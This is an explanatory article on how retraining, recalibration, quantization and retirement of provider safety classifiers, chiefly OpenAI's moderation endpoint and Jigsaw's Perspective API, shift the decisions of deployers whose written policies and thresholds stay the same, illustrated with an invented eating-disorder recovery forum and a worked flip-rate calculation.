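# Safety classifier updates that change how unchanged deployer policies are enforced

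## How a written policy becomes a decision, and what a classifier update changes

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that labels content as violating or not violating a definition of harm, often with a score. Social networks, game companies and chatbot makers run classifiers over posts, messages and images because there is far more of this material than human moderators could read. Few of these businesses train their own classifier. A provider trains the classifier and decides when to change it. The business that applies it to its own users' content is the deployer, and the deployer policy specifies what that business wants blocked. Some deployers reach the classifier through a host, a company that serves a model someone else trained. Providers continue to retrain and replace their models, and after an update the same policy can produce different decisions about the same content.

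The deployer in this invented example is a small forum where people recovering from eating disorders and self-harm support one another. Members may write about what they have been through, but they may not encourage self-harm or share methods. The volunteers who run the forum wrote this rule two years ago and have not changed it. A member posts about a relapse, saying that she is back in treatment and mentioning in passing how she hid the relapse from her family. Two sensible moderators could disagree about this post, because most of it describes her experience, but one sentence arguably describes a method.

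### From policy to action

The forum's software sends the text of the post to the provider's classifier. The classifier uses its weights, the numbers set during training, to give the text a score between 0 and 1 for each of the provider's harm categories. The post scores 0.82 in the category for encouragement and instructions. The forum treats a post as violating if its score is at or above a threshold, which the volunteers have set at 0.80. The software therefore blocks this post until a volunteer has read it, which is the action they chose for violating posts. In symbols, the software blocks *x* if *f(x)* ≥ *t*, where *x* is the post, *f* is the classifier, which the provider controls, and *t* is the threshold, which the forum controls.

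Now the provider updates the classifier and the same post scores 0.74. That is below 0.80, so the post goes straight up.

The provider may have changed the score without changing its view of eating disorders. Suppose annotators had judged only 74% of the posts that the old classifier scored around 0.82 to be violating. Lowering those scores to 0.74 would make them more accurate as probabilities. Engineers call this recalibration. The decision would still flip, because the volunteers chose the 0.80 threshold on the old scale. If the provider shifted every score but kept the posts in the same order, the forum could restore all its old decisions by moving the threshold to the new equivalent of 0.80, but someone there would have to know that the scale had changed.

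OpenAI's *Moderation*, the guide to the company's free moderation service, warns that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model and that custom policies built on category scores "may need recalibration over time". The guide also tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as an automatic blocking decision. The service also returns a true-or-false field named "flagged". A deployer who relies on that field has no threshold to maintain, but lets OpenAI choose the cut-off as well as the model.

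### Two forms of deployer policy

The forum's policy in this example is a numerical threshold on a category that the provider defines. Many deployer policies take this form, with a threshold or a setting such as "block most" for each harm on the provider's list. OpenAI, for instance, has a general self-harm category for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" such acts, which would catch most of what the forum exists to discuss. A narrower category, covering encouragement, instructions and advice, is close to the forum's own rule but doesn't specify whether one sentence about hiding a relapse counts as advice.

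Training determines how a classifier handles cases that its written definitions leave open. The category definitions in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) are a sentence or two each. The same document describes how OpenAI builds the training data, in a loop that combines de-identified real-world data, expert annotation, synthetic examples and active learning (a method for picking the examples most worth labelling). The annotators' decisions on posts like the one about the relapse are, in effect, the rest of the definition. According to *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026), conventional classifiers in general get their boundary between violating and acceptable content from a particular annotation scheme and body of training data. A provider can therefore move the boundary by adding data, without changing the published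 definition.

The other form is free text. A policy-following classifier takes the deployer's written policy and each piece of content as input, so the condition becomes *f(p, x)*, where *p* is the policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one such model. The deployer supplies its own definitions, exceptions and examples, and can revise them without retraining anything. This looks like a clear improvement for the forum, because the volunteers could write that accounts of relapse are welcome and that concealment tips are not.

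Policy writers cannot foresee every case, and different models fill the gaps differently. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave the written policy of the social network Bluesky to a range of models. Human annotators judged 2.7% of 1,000 randomly drawn posts unsafe, while Llama 4 flagged 6.68%, a Mistral model 9.72%, and Shieldstral, a classifier trained specifically to follow arbitrary policies, 34.21%. In another comparison, Google's Gemma 4 tended to label certain posts "rude" that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 passed as safe. When asked for the relevant policy passages, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers then judged which model's decision was better where the two disagreed, and agreed with each other only modestly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement and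 0 is chance).

Gemma and Qwen are different models from different companies, though they agreed on most posts. Two successive versions of one classifier would probably differ less, so the gap between 6.68% and 34.21% is not an estimate of an update's effect. Still, the gap makes it hard to argue that the policy text alone determines the decision.

*Shieldstral* (2026) suggests where the difference comes from. Each training dataset came with instructions that asked for strict, moderate or lenient treatment, and the model learned what "strict" means from the labels in the datasets marked that way. When a deployer writes "apply a strict standard", the provider's training data therefore determines what "strict" means in practice. Shieldstral also combines the two forms of policy, since it takes a free-text question, returns a continuous score and applies a threshold of 0.5. A deployer of such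 a model is exposed to changes both in how the model interprets the question and in the scale of the score.

### What can change, and who hears of it

The simplest case is when a provider retrains the model behind an alias, which is a model name that the provider can point to a new model. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists an alias, "omni-moderation-latest", and a snapshot, "omni-moderation-2024-09-26", which is a dated model meant to stay the same until OpenAI retires it. Pinning means calling the snapshot instead of the alias, or running stored weights on one's own machines. If the forum calls the alias, its classifier can change overnight even though its code, threshold and rule stay the same.

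Deployers cannot always tell which model they are calling. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) compared the public documentation of five commercial moderation services. All five listed an API version, but only Google's Natural Language API and OpenAI's moderation service gave a date for the model, and only Google's gave a model version. An API version fixes the format of requests and responses, and it can stay the same however many times the model is retrained.

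Pinning a classifier snapshot only postpones change. OpenAI already marks "text-moderation-007", a snapshot of its older text-only moderation model, as deprecated, and once a provider shuts a snapshot down, the deployer has to switch to the replacement or leave the provider. The provider does at least set a date for the shutdown. For the general-purpose model GPT-5.1, OpenAI gave notice on October 1, 2026, set the shutdown for April 1, 2027, and recommended a successor. Six months is enough time to compare two models if the deployer has kept content to test them on. A provider can also announce a new classifier under a new name before retiring the old one, as OpenAI did in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024).

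A serving change alters how a classifier is run without retraining the model. The provider may edit the system prompt, a standing instruction that accompanies every request, or change the default for a filter that the deployer never set. The provider or host may also store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026), in *Same Text, Different Prediction*, trained 180 small text classifiers and changed one serving condition at a time. Moving from full precision to a common 16-bit format flipped no labels for a classifier built on BERT, an older language model, but flipped about one percent of labels for one type built on GPT-2. Probabilities could also shift by tens of percentage points without changing the label. A deployer that applies its own threshold to those probabilities could then get a different decision even when the provider's label is the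 same.

Changes in how a production model is served can also change its decisions. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested two models that Cloudflare built to choose among fixed options. Compressing the weights to 4 bits flipped between 3.5% and 5.8% of 2,400 test decisions, depending on the model and the format. Restarting a server with identical settings flipped as many as 22 decisions, though none in several configurations. An online post, *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, reports that the same models behaved differently, sometimes substantially so, through OpenAI's newer interface than through its older one. It says that only fine-tuned models (models given extra training for a particular customer's purpose) may be affected, but this had not been checked. The same mechanism applies to the forum, but the percentages do not,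 because none of this work measured a commercial safety classifier under a deployer's own policy.

Finally, the deployer itself may move a threshold, switch hosts or tidy up the wording of its policy, and even a change of wording can alter a decision. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an AI agent that had paraphrased material from a public health website. A DeepSeek model acting as judge passed this conduct as safe in all three runs. Given a rewrite of the policy that kept its meaning, the same model called the same conduct an unauthorised disclosure. This is a single case, which the paper presents as a failure. It suggests that a provider who rewords a system prompt could also flip decisions, though the experiment did not test that.

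Changes that affect enforcement range from silent to announced. A change of numerical precision is usually the most silent, because the model keeps its name and there is no release to announce. Retraining behind an alias comes next. A general warning that scores may drift does not name a date or a model, so the retraining still counts as a silent update, one that reaches the deployer without prior, specific notice. Retirement is near the announced end, and the deployer is certain to know only about its own edits. Providers could make most of these changes less silent by emailing deployers, but they may not see a need to. OpenAI's API reference, in an unofficial copy from 2025, classes changes in how models respond to prompts between snapshots as backwards-compatible, and advises developers to pin versions and run their own tests.

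### Flips and the flip rate

A flip is an item that the old and new classifiers decide differently under the same deployer policy, and the flip rate is the share of items that flip. Suppose the forum kept 10,000 old posts as a replay set, meaning items to run through both classifiers, and each classifier blocks 500.

| | New classifier blocks | New classifier passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier blocks | 400 | 100 | 500 |
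| Old classifier passes | 100 | 9,400 | 9,500 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The block rate is 5% both before and after the update, so a dashboard that tracks it would show no change. But 100 posts are newly blocked and 100 newly passed, for a total of 200 flips and a flip rate of 2%. Even that rate understates the change, since a fifth of the posts the forum used to block now pass.

If the two classifiers block shares *a* and *b* of the items, and *c* is the share that both block, the flip rate is *a* + *b* − 2*c*. Here that is 5% + 5% − 8% = 2%. The block rates alone don't determine *c*, so if both are 5%, the flip rate could be anything from zero to 10%.

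The example also rules out a pure recalibration. If the provider had only rescaled the scores and kept their order, a fixed threshold would flip decisions in only one direction, either from allowed to blocked or from blocked to allowed. Flips in both directions at an equal block rate mean that the new classifier ranks the posts differently, so no new threshold will restore the old decisions.

Researchers have studied the same quantity for years under the name of predictive churn. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model with 90% accuracy whose replacement reaches 91%. At best, the new model corrects 1% of predictions and changes no others. At worst, the two models err on entirely different cases, and 19% of predictions change, which is the sum of the two error rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network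 Predictions* (2021) also derives this limit and concludes that churn cannot be determined from accuracy figures. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) popularized the word "flips" by counting answers that went from right to wrong, or the reverse, when engineers compressed a language model. The flip rate used for the forum is simpler because calculating it doesn't require knowing which decision was right.

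Measured cases can closely resemble the invented one. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), compressing Qwen2.5-7B, a language model used to judge other models' answers, changed 6.37% of its decisions. Of these, 94 changed one way and 96 the other, and accuracy moved by 0.07 points. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested one compressed model on 31,275 questions and found a net change of six correct answers, although 436 individual answers got worse.

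*The Vulnerability Window* gives a simple model of which decisions flip when a classifier is compressed. An item's margin is the distance between its score and the point where the decision changes. Compression adds a little random noise to the margin, and the decision flips when the noise is large enough to carry the item across that point. Across 30 combinations of model and compression method, at least 88.9% of flips fell on items whose margin was less than twice the typical size of the noise. The post about the relapse, which scored 0.82 against a threshold of 0.80, is such an item, and so presumably are many of the posts that the volunteers themselves would argue over. Retraining can also flip posts that were nowhere near the threshold, because it can change what the classifier has learned about a whole type of post.

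A flip can be a correction, since some of the 100 newly blocked posts may be ones the forum always wanted to catch. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes the same statistic for comparing successive versions of a system, and treats a nonzero value as a reason to inspect the flipped cases. Its stated purpose is "to make silent policy change visible".

The volunteers set the rule and can show that they never altered it. The provider changed how the rule applies, but it did not choose the 0.80 threshold and may never have heard of the forum. The member who wrote about her relapse sees neither the threshold nor the update. She may notice that her post appeared at once, while a similar one last month waited a day for approval, but if she asks the volunteers why, they may not know. It is not obvious whether the forum or the provider should explain the difference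 to her.

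## OpenAI's moderation endpoint, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI opened its moderation endpoint, a web address to which developers send content for scoring, in August 2022. In *New and improved content moderation tooling*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) presented the free service as a way to use accurate classifiers without building and maintaining them. The first classifiers screened for sexual, hateful and violent content and for the promotion of self-harm, all of which OpenAI's content policy prohibited. At launch, OpenAI supported checks only on text generated through its API. Early deployers were therefore mostly applying OpenAI's rules to the output of OpenAI's models, and it made sense for OpenAI to decide when the classifier changed.

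Use of the endpoint has since widened. By 2024 OpenAI said the companies using the service included social media platforms, and in its current guide it tells developers to use the results to "enforce your application's policy". In 2026 OpenAI began returning moderation scores inside the responses of its chat models. In the forum thread *New feature*, someone who appears to be a member of staff explained that the scores were meant to help developers enforce their own policies and chosen thresholds. An update to the classifier now affects how developers' own rules are enforced.

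### "Latest" and "stable"

In the early years, OpenAI offered two aliases for its moderation model, according to a copy of its explanation still published by Portkey, a company that routes developers' requests to AI models. Requests went by default to text-moderation-latest, which OpenAI would upgrade automatically so that deployers always had its most accurate model. Deployers could instead choose text-moderation-stable, which might be slightly less accurate. OpenAI promised "advanced notice" before updating the stable version, without specifying how much, so the model behind that alias could change too.

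On August 24, 2023, OpenAI emailed developers that text-moderation-latest would change the next day. One developer posted the email in *Moderation Model Changed*. OpenAI promised improved performance across all categories and said "No action is required". The stable alias would not change for the moment, and OpenAI suggested it to anyone who preferred a static version.

Deployers who read the email in time learned which alias would change, on what day, and how to avoid the change, but not how the scores would move. "Improved performance" could mean that the new model caught more violating posts, raised fewer false alarms, or both, and a deployer would adjust a threshold differently in each case. No action was required to keep the software running, but the email left out whether a threshold of 0.80 would still block the same posts.

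The developer who posted the email had never named a model in a request and asked whether the change applied. Another forum user thought it did not, but recommended checking for false positives and described the change as "just hitting a new moderation model on the backend". According to OpenAI's explanation, requests that named no model went to "latest", so this developer's classifier was about to change.

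A day is too short to test a classifier properly, but the stable alias was still useful. A deployer could switch to it by changing one line of code, then send the same posts to both aliases and take its time comparing the decisions. This would have worked best if "stable" was the model that "latest" had been until that day, which was not clear from the email.

Less than four weeks later, the endpoint started returning wrong scores. *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023), an incident report on OpenAI's status page, gives the start as around 3pm on September 19 in its first entry, but that entry is time-stamped 3:30 that morning. The next day, OpenAI restored "a previous working version" and declared the incident over at 11:00 Pacific time. The fault therefore lasted between 20 and 32 hours, and it affected ChatGPT as well as the API. OpenAI did not report the cause, which categories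 were wrong, or whether the scores were too high or too low.

OpenAI fixed the problem by restoring an earlier version, which suggests that a recent change had caused it. A deployer calling an alias could not restore that version itself and could only wait or switch its moderation off. Posts that the faulty scores had blocked or let through would have stayed that way unless the deployer had stored them and scored them again, and the incident report contained no suggestion to do this.

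The distinction between the two aliases disappeared on January 25, 2024, when OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced text-moderation-007 and told developers that both "latest" and "stable" had already moved to it. OpenAI may have emailed users of the stable alias beforehand, as it had promised, but the announcement doesn't mention it. Users of the chat model alias gpt-3.5-turbo got more time, since they would move to a new snapshot two weeks after its launch. OpenAI did not explain the difference, but it may be because chat users see changed wording at once, while a changed moderation score is easy to miss.

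From then on, deployers who had chosen the text-moderation-stable alias to avoid frequent model changes were calling the same model as everyone else. OpenAI's documentation page for the alias lists text-moderation-007 as its only snapshot.

### A new model and a new scale

On September 26, 2024, OpenAI launched omni-moderation, a classifier built on GPT-4o. It accepted images as well as text for six of its categories. It also added one category for instructions or advice on wrongdoing and another for instructions or advice on wrongdoing that involves violence. OpenAI released it under a new name and left the old aliases unchanged, so deployers were not upgraded automatically. They could run both models side by side for 13 months.

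OpenAI reported that the new model improved on the old one by 42% in an internal test of 40 languages, and that it did better in 98% of them. The gain was 70% for languages with little training data, such as Khmer, and the Telugu result was 6.4 times the old one. A forum user had shown that an earlier snapshot, text-moderation-006, scored a threat to kill someone with an axe at 0.996 for violence in English but only 0.007 in Finnish.

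A deployer cannot use the 42% figure to predict what would happen at a particular threshold, because OpenAI measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on the order of the scores. Precision is the share of flagged items that violate the definition, and recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold falls, and a larger area under it means that the classifier is better at ranking violating items above acceptable ones. If OpenAI had halved every score, the area would have been the same, but a deployer with a threshold of 0.80 would have stopped blocking anything. Because the area increased, the order of the scores must have changed, so the move to omni-moderation was more than a recalibration.

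OpenAI also recalibrated the scores, so that each was now supposed to represent the probability that the content violates the relevant policy. It expected scores to be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". In the launch notice on its developer forum, *Upgrading the Moderation API with a new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI concluded that thresholds set with one model "should work very similarly" with the next.

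This is a benefit because 0.80 then keeps its meaning when the model changes. But calibration alone does not keep decisions the same. Suppose 5% of the posts on the recovery forum break its rule. A classifier that scored every post 0.05 would be perfectly calibrated and would block nothing at a threshold of 0.80. A classifier that scored the violating posts 1 and all the others 0 would also be perfectly calibrated, but would block the whole 5%. Real successors will differ much less than this, but they can still assign different probabilities to the same post, and the member writing about her relapse is affected by the score on her own post, not by the average. The probabilities also refer to OpenAI's category definitions and to the content OpenAI used for calibration, which may not look much like a forum where nearly every post mentions self-harm.

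In any case the promise covered moves from omni-moderation to later models. It did nothing for deployers arriving from text-moderation, whose thresholds belonged to the old scale. A developer in the same forum thread scored one text with both models:

| Category | Old model | omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Hate | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Violence | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Graphic violence | 0.46 | 0.18 |
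| Self-harm | 0.00006 | 0.0047 |
| Illicit | no score | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.80 for harassment, this text would have gone from allowed to blocked. With a threshold of 0.40 for graphic violence alone, it would have gone from blocked to allowed. The self-harm score rose nearly eightfold but stayed close to zero, so the change matters only to a deployer that had set a very low threshold. The table covers a single text, which the developer did not show, so it illustrates the kind of shift but not its usual size.

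Deployers who relied on the "flagged" field had no thresholds of their own to rescale, but OpenAI's guide does not give the cut-offs behind that field. The cut-offs evidently differ by category and are not all 0.5. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reports that an image was flagged for violence with a score of 0.35, while an example in OpenAI's guide was not flagged for graphic violence with a score of 0.38.

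*Dealing with Moderation API False Positives* describes a company in Brazil that blocked every message the endpoint flagged. One of its customers wrote in Portuguese that a time clock had failed to register some employees. The verb for clocking in can also mean to beat someone, and the endpoint flagged the message with a violence score of 35.6%. If that score was calibrated, the classifier had put the chance of a violation at about one in three, so the company was blocking a message that the classifier rated as probably harmless. Because of the new categories, deployers who block everything flagged have also presumably added a ban on advice about wrongdoing just by changing models, whether or not their written rules contain one.

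### Retirement of the old models

OpenAI announced the retirement of text-moderation on April 28, 2025, and shut it down 182 days later, on October 27. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of retirements, shows that the snapshot text-moderation-007 and both aliases were shut down together. OpenAI recommended omni-moderation as the replacement. The stable alias kept its name until the shutdown, after which deployers who relied on it had to accept the new classifier or find another provider.

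As the deadline approached, adharbertwork described one deployer's attempt to switch in *Omni-moderation-latest is way too sensitive*. The deployer checked a few thousand items a day, with custom thresholds meant to make the old classifier less sensitive. The old classifier had flagged about 10 items a day, but in tests the new model flagged about 1,000. Raising the thresholds had not brought the number close to the old level.

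This is a single, apparently unverified report about a change that OpenAI had announced six months earlier. It came from a test, so users may not have had anything blocked. It also does not establish which model was right, since the old one may have missed a lot when it flagged only 10 items. If the numbers are roughly correct, though, at least 990 items a day would have been classified differently under the same deployer policy.

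Another forum user answered that OpenAI had rescaled the scores and that the developer would have to reset every threshold. Rescaling probably explains part of the jump, but it is less clear why raising the thresholds did so little. The software may have been reading OpenAI's true-or-false fields, which don't depend on the deployer's thresholds, or it may have counted the two new categories. The post does not include enough detail to tell. As a stopgap, the same user suggested treating an item as violating only if OpenAI flagged it and its score exceeded the deployer's own threshold. This limits overblocking during the move but lets some flagged content through.

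Some deployers missed the deadline. On December 4, 2025, more than five weeks after the shutdown, toddviola (2025) posted a small patch for a module that connects websites built with Drupal, a free publishing system, to OpenAI. The patch switched the module to omni-moderation, and toddviola reported that it worked in a test on one website. A patch like this looks like a routine repair to a site owner, and little about it suggests that the thresholds need attention, even though the new classifier has a new scale and new categories.

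A careful deployer would have compared the two models while both were available. Portkey's *Benchmarking the new moderation model from OpenAI* did this on three public datasets and published the script. It calculated precision, recall, false positive rates and speed, but not the flip rate. Since October 2025, deployers have been unable to repeat the comparison through OpenAI's endpoint, so they can find out what the move changed only if they kept the old scores together with the content.

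### Whether the current alias has moved

Developers have used omni-moderation-latest for more than two years, and throughout that time OpenAI has warned that upgrades will come. Mistral gives a similar warning about its own moderation service. The obvious question is whether OpenAI has upgraded anything since September 2024.

OpenAI's documentation gives no sign that the model behind the omni-moderation-latest alias has changed since its release. The OpenAI model page lists one snapshot for the alias, omni-moderation-2024-09-26. OpenAI's June 2026 information for developers still describes that snapshot, with test results from the day of its release. The "continuous improvement loop" mentioned in the same document refers to how OpenAI assembled the training data, not to constant retraining. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Moderations*, the technical reference for the endpoint, still listed no later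 dated model.

This evidence is decent but not conclusive. The technical reference still lists text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable as valid names more than a year after OpenAI shut them down, so OpenAI evidently does not keep the page strictly up to date. A change in how OpenAI serves the model also would not produce a new snapshot name. Forum users sometimes suspect OpenAI of silently altering the classifier. The person who advised adharbertwork did too, but offered no evidence.

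Each response from the endpoint has a field for the model, so a deployer that stored responses from the old classifiers could have found the day the classifier changed. The field contained text-moderation-006 in the responses in Ben's thread, and text-moderation-007 in later ones that a developer pasted into *Choose the latest Moderation model*, even though the request had specified no model. When the same developer requested omni-moderation-latest, the field contained only that alias, as it does in the example in OpenAI's guide. OpenAI's launch notice had shown omni-moderation-001 there. If live responses still contain only the alias, OpenAI could switch the alias to a new model without changing the field in a deployer's logs. One pasted response is weak evidence of how the endpoint behaves today, but any deployer can check by sending a request.

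As a simple precaution, deployers can pin omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which is just as accurate as the alias as long as the alias points to that snapshot. Few are likely to do so unprompted, because the code examples in OpenAI's guide all use the alias. A deployer who wants a classifier that OpenAI cannot retire has to run stored weights, such as those of gpt-oss-safeguard.

### Notice of retirement and notice of an upgrade

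OpenAI gives fairly generous notice before retiring a model: at least six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and perhaps two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires faster retirement. It emails customers who are actively using the model, and says the notice period gives them time to evaluate the replacement and test their applications.

These minimums apply to retirement. For a new model behind omni-moderation-latest, deployers have only the undated recalibration warning in the moderation guide. A deployer can act on that warning only after learning the model has changed, and would then have to score a sample of its own content with the new model, have people judge the items near the threshold, and choose a new cut-off.

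The recovery forum could therefore get six months to prepare if OpenAI retired the classifier but no time if OpenAI replaced it behind the alias, even though both changes might affect the relapse post in the same way. The likely reason is that only a retirement interrupts service. It makes software fail with an error, which customers notice immediately, whereas after an upgrade the endpoint keeps returning scores in the same format.

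OpenAI has sometimes done more than it promises. Its August 2023 email gave one day's notice of a change to an alias that OpenAI had reserved the right to upgrade automatically. OpenAI's *Changelog*, a dated list of product changes, records an update to a chat alias on June 24, 2026, so OpenAI logs at least some changes of this type. A dated entry would let a moderation deployer work out afterwards why its decisions had shifted, but would not help it prepare for the change.

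### The case for upgrading automatically

OpenAI argues that automatic upgrades give every deployer the company's most accurate model. This is a good argument for many deployers, because the service is free and many of its users are small teams that chose it to avoid maintaining a classifier. A volunteer-run forum that pinned a model in 2023 and forgot about it would have kept using a classifier that could miss a death threat in Finnish, and would have continued failing to enforce its unchanged written policy in most of the world's languages.

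When OpenAI launched omni-moderation, requests that named no model were not upgraded automatically and continued to go to the old classifier. In *Choose the latest Moderation model*, a developer noted that OpenAI's reference already listed omni-moderation as the default. The developer discovered the problem with the prompt "Which artist could help with a murder?", which the old model passed and the new one flagged, and urged others to name the new model explicitly. The developer saw the unchanged enforcement as a fault because deployers who wanted the better classifier were unknowingly still using the old one.

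The argument is strongest for deployers who rely on the "flagged" field and want OpenAI's judgement, since an upgrade gives them more of what they asked for. It is weaker for those who have tuned thresholds to their own community, as OpenAI encourages. A model that is more accurate by OpenAI's definitions can be worse for the recovery forum, which allows depictions of self-harm. If the model becomes better at recognising these depictions, it can push their scores above the threshold that the volunteers were using to keep those posts up.

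OpenAI can serve both groups by letting deployers choose when to move, as it largely did from 2024 to 2025. Running two classifiers costs money, and OpenAI charges for neither, so keeping both indefinitely would be a lot to ask. It would cost much less to make the new snapshot available for testing and email deployers a few weeks before moving the alias. OpenAI gave gpt-3.5-turbo users two weeks' notice in the same announcement in which it moved both moderation aliases immediately.

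## Perspective API's changing toxicity scores and its closure

Perspective API, a free service for scoring comments, does not let deployers pin a snapshot, whereas OpenAI's moderation endpoint lets them pin one until OpenAI retires it. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched Perspective API in 2017. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the service was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman told Tech Brew (2023) that the New York Times, Reddit and a range of news sites and forums used it to flag content for their moderators. The service closes at the end of 2026.

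### How deployers turned scores into rules

Perspective's main category is toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as comments so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that they would probably make people leave a conversation. Perspective can also score severe toxicity, insults, profanity, identity attacks, threats and sexually explicit language. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and is supposed to be the probability that a reader would see the comment that way, so a toxicity score of 0.8 should mean that 8 in 10 readers would find the comment toxic.

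Deployers had to decide for themselves what to do with a comment that scored 0.8. Coral, which makes commenting software for news organisations, set its default threshold at 0.8. Coral's *Toxic Comments* explains that the software warns anyone whose comment scores higher and lets them rewrite it. If the new version still exceeds the threshold, the software holds it back for a moderator to accept or reject.

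The forum software company Discourse offered an official Perspective plugin with two thresholds. The plugin asked users whether they really wanted to post if their text scored above the first, and it flagged published posts for moderators if they scored above the second. Discourse suggested 0.85 for the warning and said that a threshold above 0.9 should flag only highly toxic posts. Forum administrators could also choose between the standard toxicity model and the severe one, which was less sensitive to friendly swearing, and the appropriate threshold depended on that choice. Discourse considered 0.7 reasonable for the severe model.

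In its guide for new users of Perspective API, Jigsaw promised deployers "full control over its integration and function" and recommended that they use the service to support human moderators, never to replace them. Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, advised against automated moderation because the models made too many errors. Coral and Discourse largely followed this advice by leaving the final decision to a person. Human review gives some protection when an update pushes harmless posts above the threshold, because a moderator can release them, but much less when an update pushes abusive posts below it, because those posts never reach the moderator's queue.

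### The RealToxicityPrompts rescoring

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis et al., 2023) measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. It used RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset of about 100,000 sentences from web pages that other researchers had built to test whether language models produce toxic text. Those researchers split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation, and scored both with Perspective before September 2020. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective in February 2023.

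| | Published scores (2020) | Rescored (February 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts above 0.5 | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Other prompts | 77,272 | 87,475 |
| Mean prompt score | 0.29 | 0.19 |

By these counts, the number of prompts above 0.5 fell by 46%, although the paper reports a 49% drop. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went from non-toxic to toxic, a flip rate of about 10%.

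Some of the largest changes were clearly corrections. The toxicity score fell from 0.87 to 0.01 for the beginning of a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and from 0.78 to 0.02 for "Are you developing an IoT product". It rose from 0.10 to 0.78 for a phrase about "consummate bullshitters". These examples were chosen for the size of the change, so they may not be typical. The words "black", "white" and "sex" were common in prompts that went from toxic to non-toxic. This could mean that the new classifier had stopped treating mentions of race and sex as abuse, or that it was missing more actual abuse. The paper reports no human judgements of the reclassified prompts that would show which explanation is right.

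If a forum held every post that scored above 0.5, and its posts' scores shifted in the same way as the prompts' scores, it would hold about 537 posts in early 2023 for every 1,000 it held in 2020. Around 475 of the original 1,000 would now be published immediately, and about 10 posts that used to be published immediately would be held. The moderators' queue would shrink by almost half, and they might well conclude that their members had become more polite.

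A real forum's figure could be very different, mainly because of how the researchers built the dataset. They chose 25,000 full sentences from each quarter of the score range, whereas most posts on an ordinary forum presumably score near the bottom. Some sentences score high only because the classifier made a mistake, and a sample with so many high scores will contain many of them. A different classifier would score some of these sentences lower even if it were no more lenient overall, so part of the drop is probably an effect of the sampling.

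Selecting text by score probably doesn't fully explain the drop, because Perspective's scores also fell for text that nobody had selected by score. Pozzobon (2023), in a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, describes rescoring the text that GPT-3 had generated from toxic prompts. The highest score among 25 continuations of each prompt, averaged over all the prompts, fell from 0.75 to 0.62 even though the text was the same.

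The forum's subject would matter too. A forum about Indonesian football had many false alarms that the new scores could have removed, while one whose members use unusual swear words might have seen its queue grow. Most prompts are also fragments of web pages, which don't look much like replies in an argument.

The deployers described above used thresholds well above 0.5. Among the dataset's full sentences, the number scoring at least 0.5 fell by half, from 50,000 to about 25,000, while the number scoring at least 0.75 fell by 79%, from 25,000 to 5,228. A forum with a high threshold may therefore have lost a larger share of its flags than the example suggests, although the sampling effect is also likely to be strongest at the top of the range. The size of the shift also depended on the model, with scores for severe toxicity and threats changing more than those for toxicity.

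### What Jigsaw told users about updates

The two sets of prompt scores are more than two years apart, so the drop could have come from many small updates. Other results in the same study show that at least some large changes happened within months. UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had been published only a few months earlier, yet its toxicity figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% when rescored. The researchers also rescored HELM, a public benchmark then about six months old. The main toxicity figure changed for 13 of its 37 models, and one OpenAI model moved 12 places in the ranking. Figures for the most recently added models stayed the same, which is consistent with Perspective having changed before they were added.

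Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such large differences. Jigsaw had an email list for news about Perspective, and Conversation AI described the list as a way to hear about new and deprecated models. But Jigsaw had told subscribers that it could not notify them of every update and that scores might change unannounced. Like OpenAI in its recalibration warning, Jigsaw told deployers that their thresholds could go out of date, but not when.

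In *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022), Jigsaw described new classifiers built on a single multilingual model. The paper appeared between the two scorings, so the new model might account for part of the shift, but Pozzobon and colleagues do not attribute the shift to it. A deployer who read the paper would have learned that the technology was changing, but would still have had to work out how the change affected a threshold of 0.8.

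Other scoring services have handled score changes better, including one at Google. Google Cloud's *Service announcements* (2021) warned users of its text-recognition service that a new model would change the distribution of confidence scores, and gave them 90 days to test it. Wikimedia ran a service that estimated the probability that a Wikipedia edit was damaging, and returned the model's version number with every score (Wikimedia, 2016). In Wikimedia's example, retraining lowered one edit's score from 0.29 to 0.18, and the version number changed from 0.1.1 to 0.1.2.

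*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective, and reports that Jigsaw retrained the classifier silently, with no changelog and no way to pin a version. Researchers therefore could not compare results over time. They also used Perspective to filter language models' training text, to label training data for other toxicity classifiers, and then to grade the resulting models. An error in Perspective could pass through all of these stages unnoticed, because the tool that checked the result had the same error.

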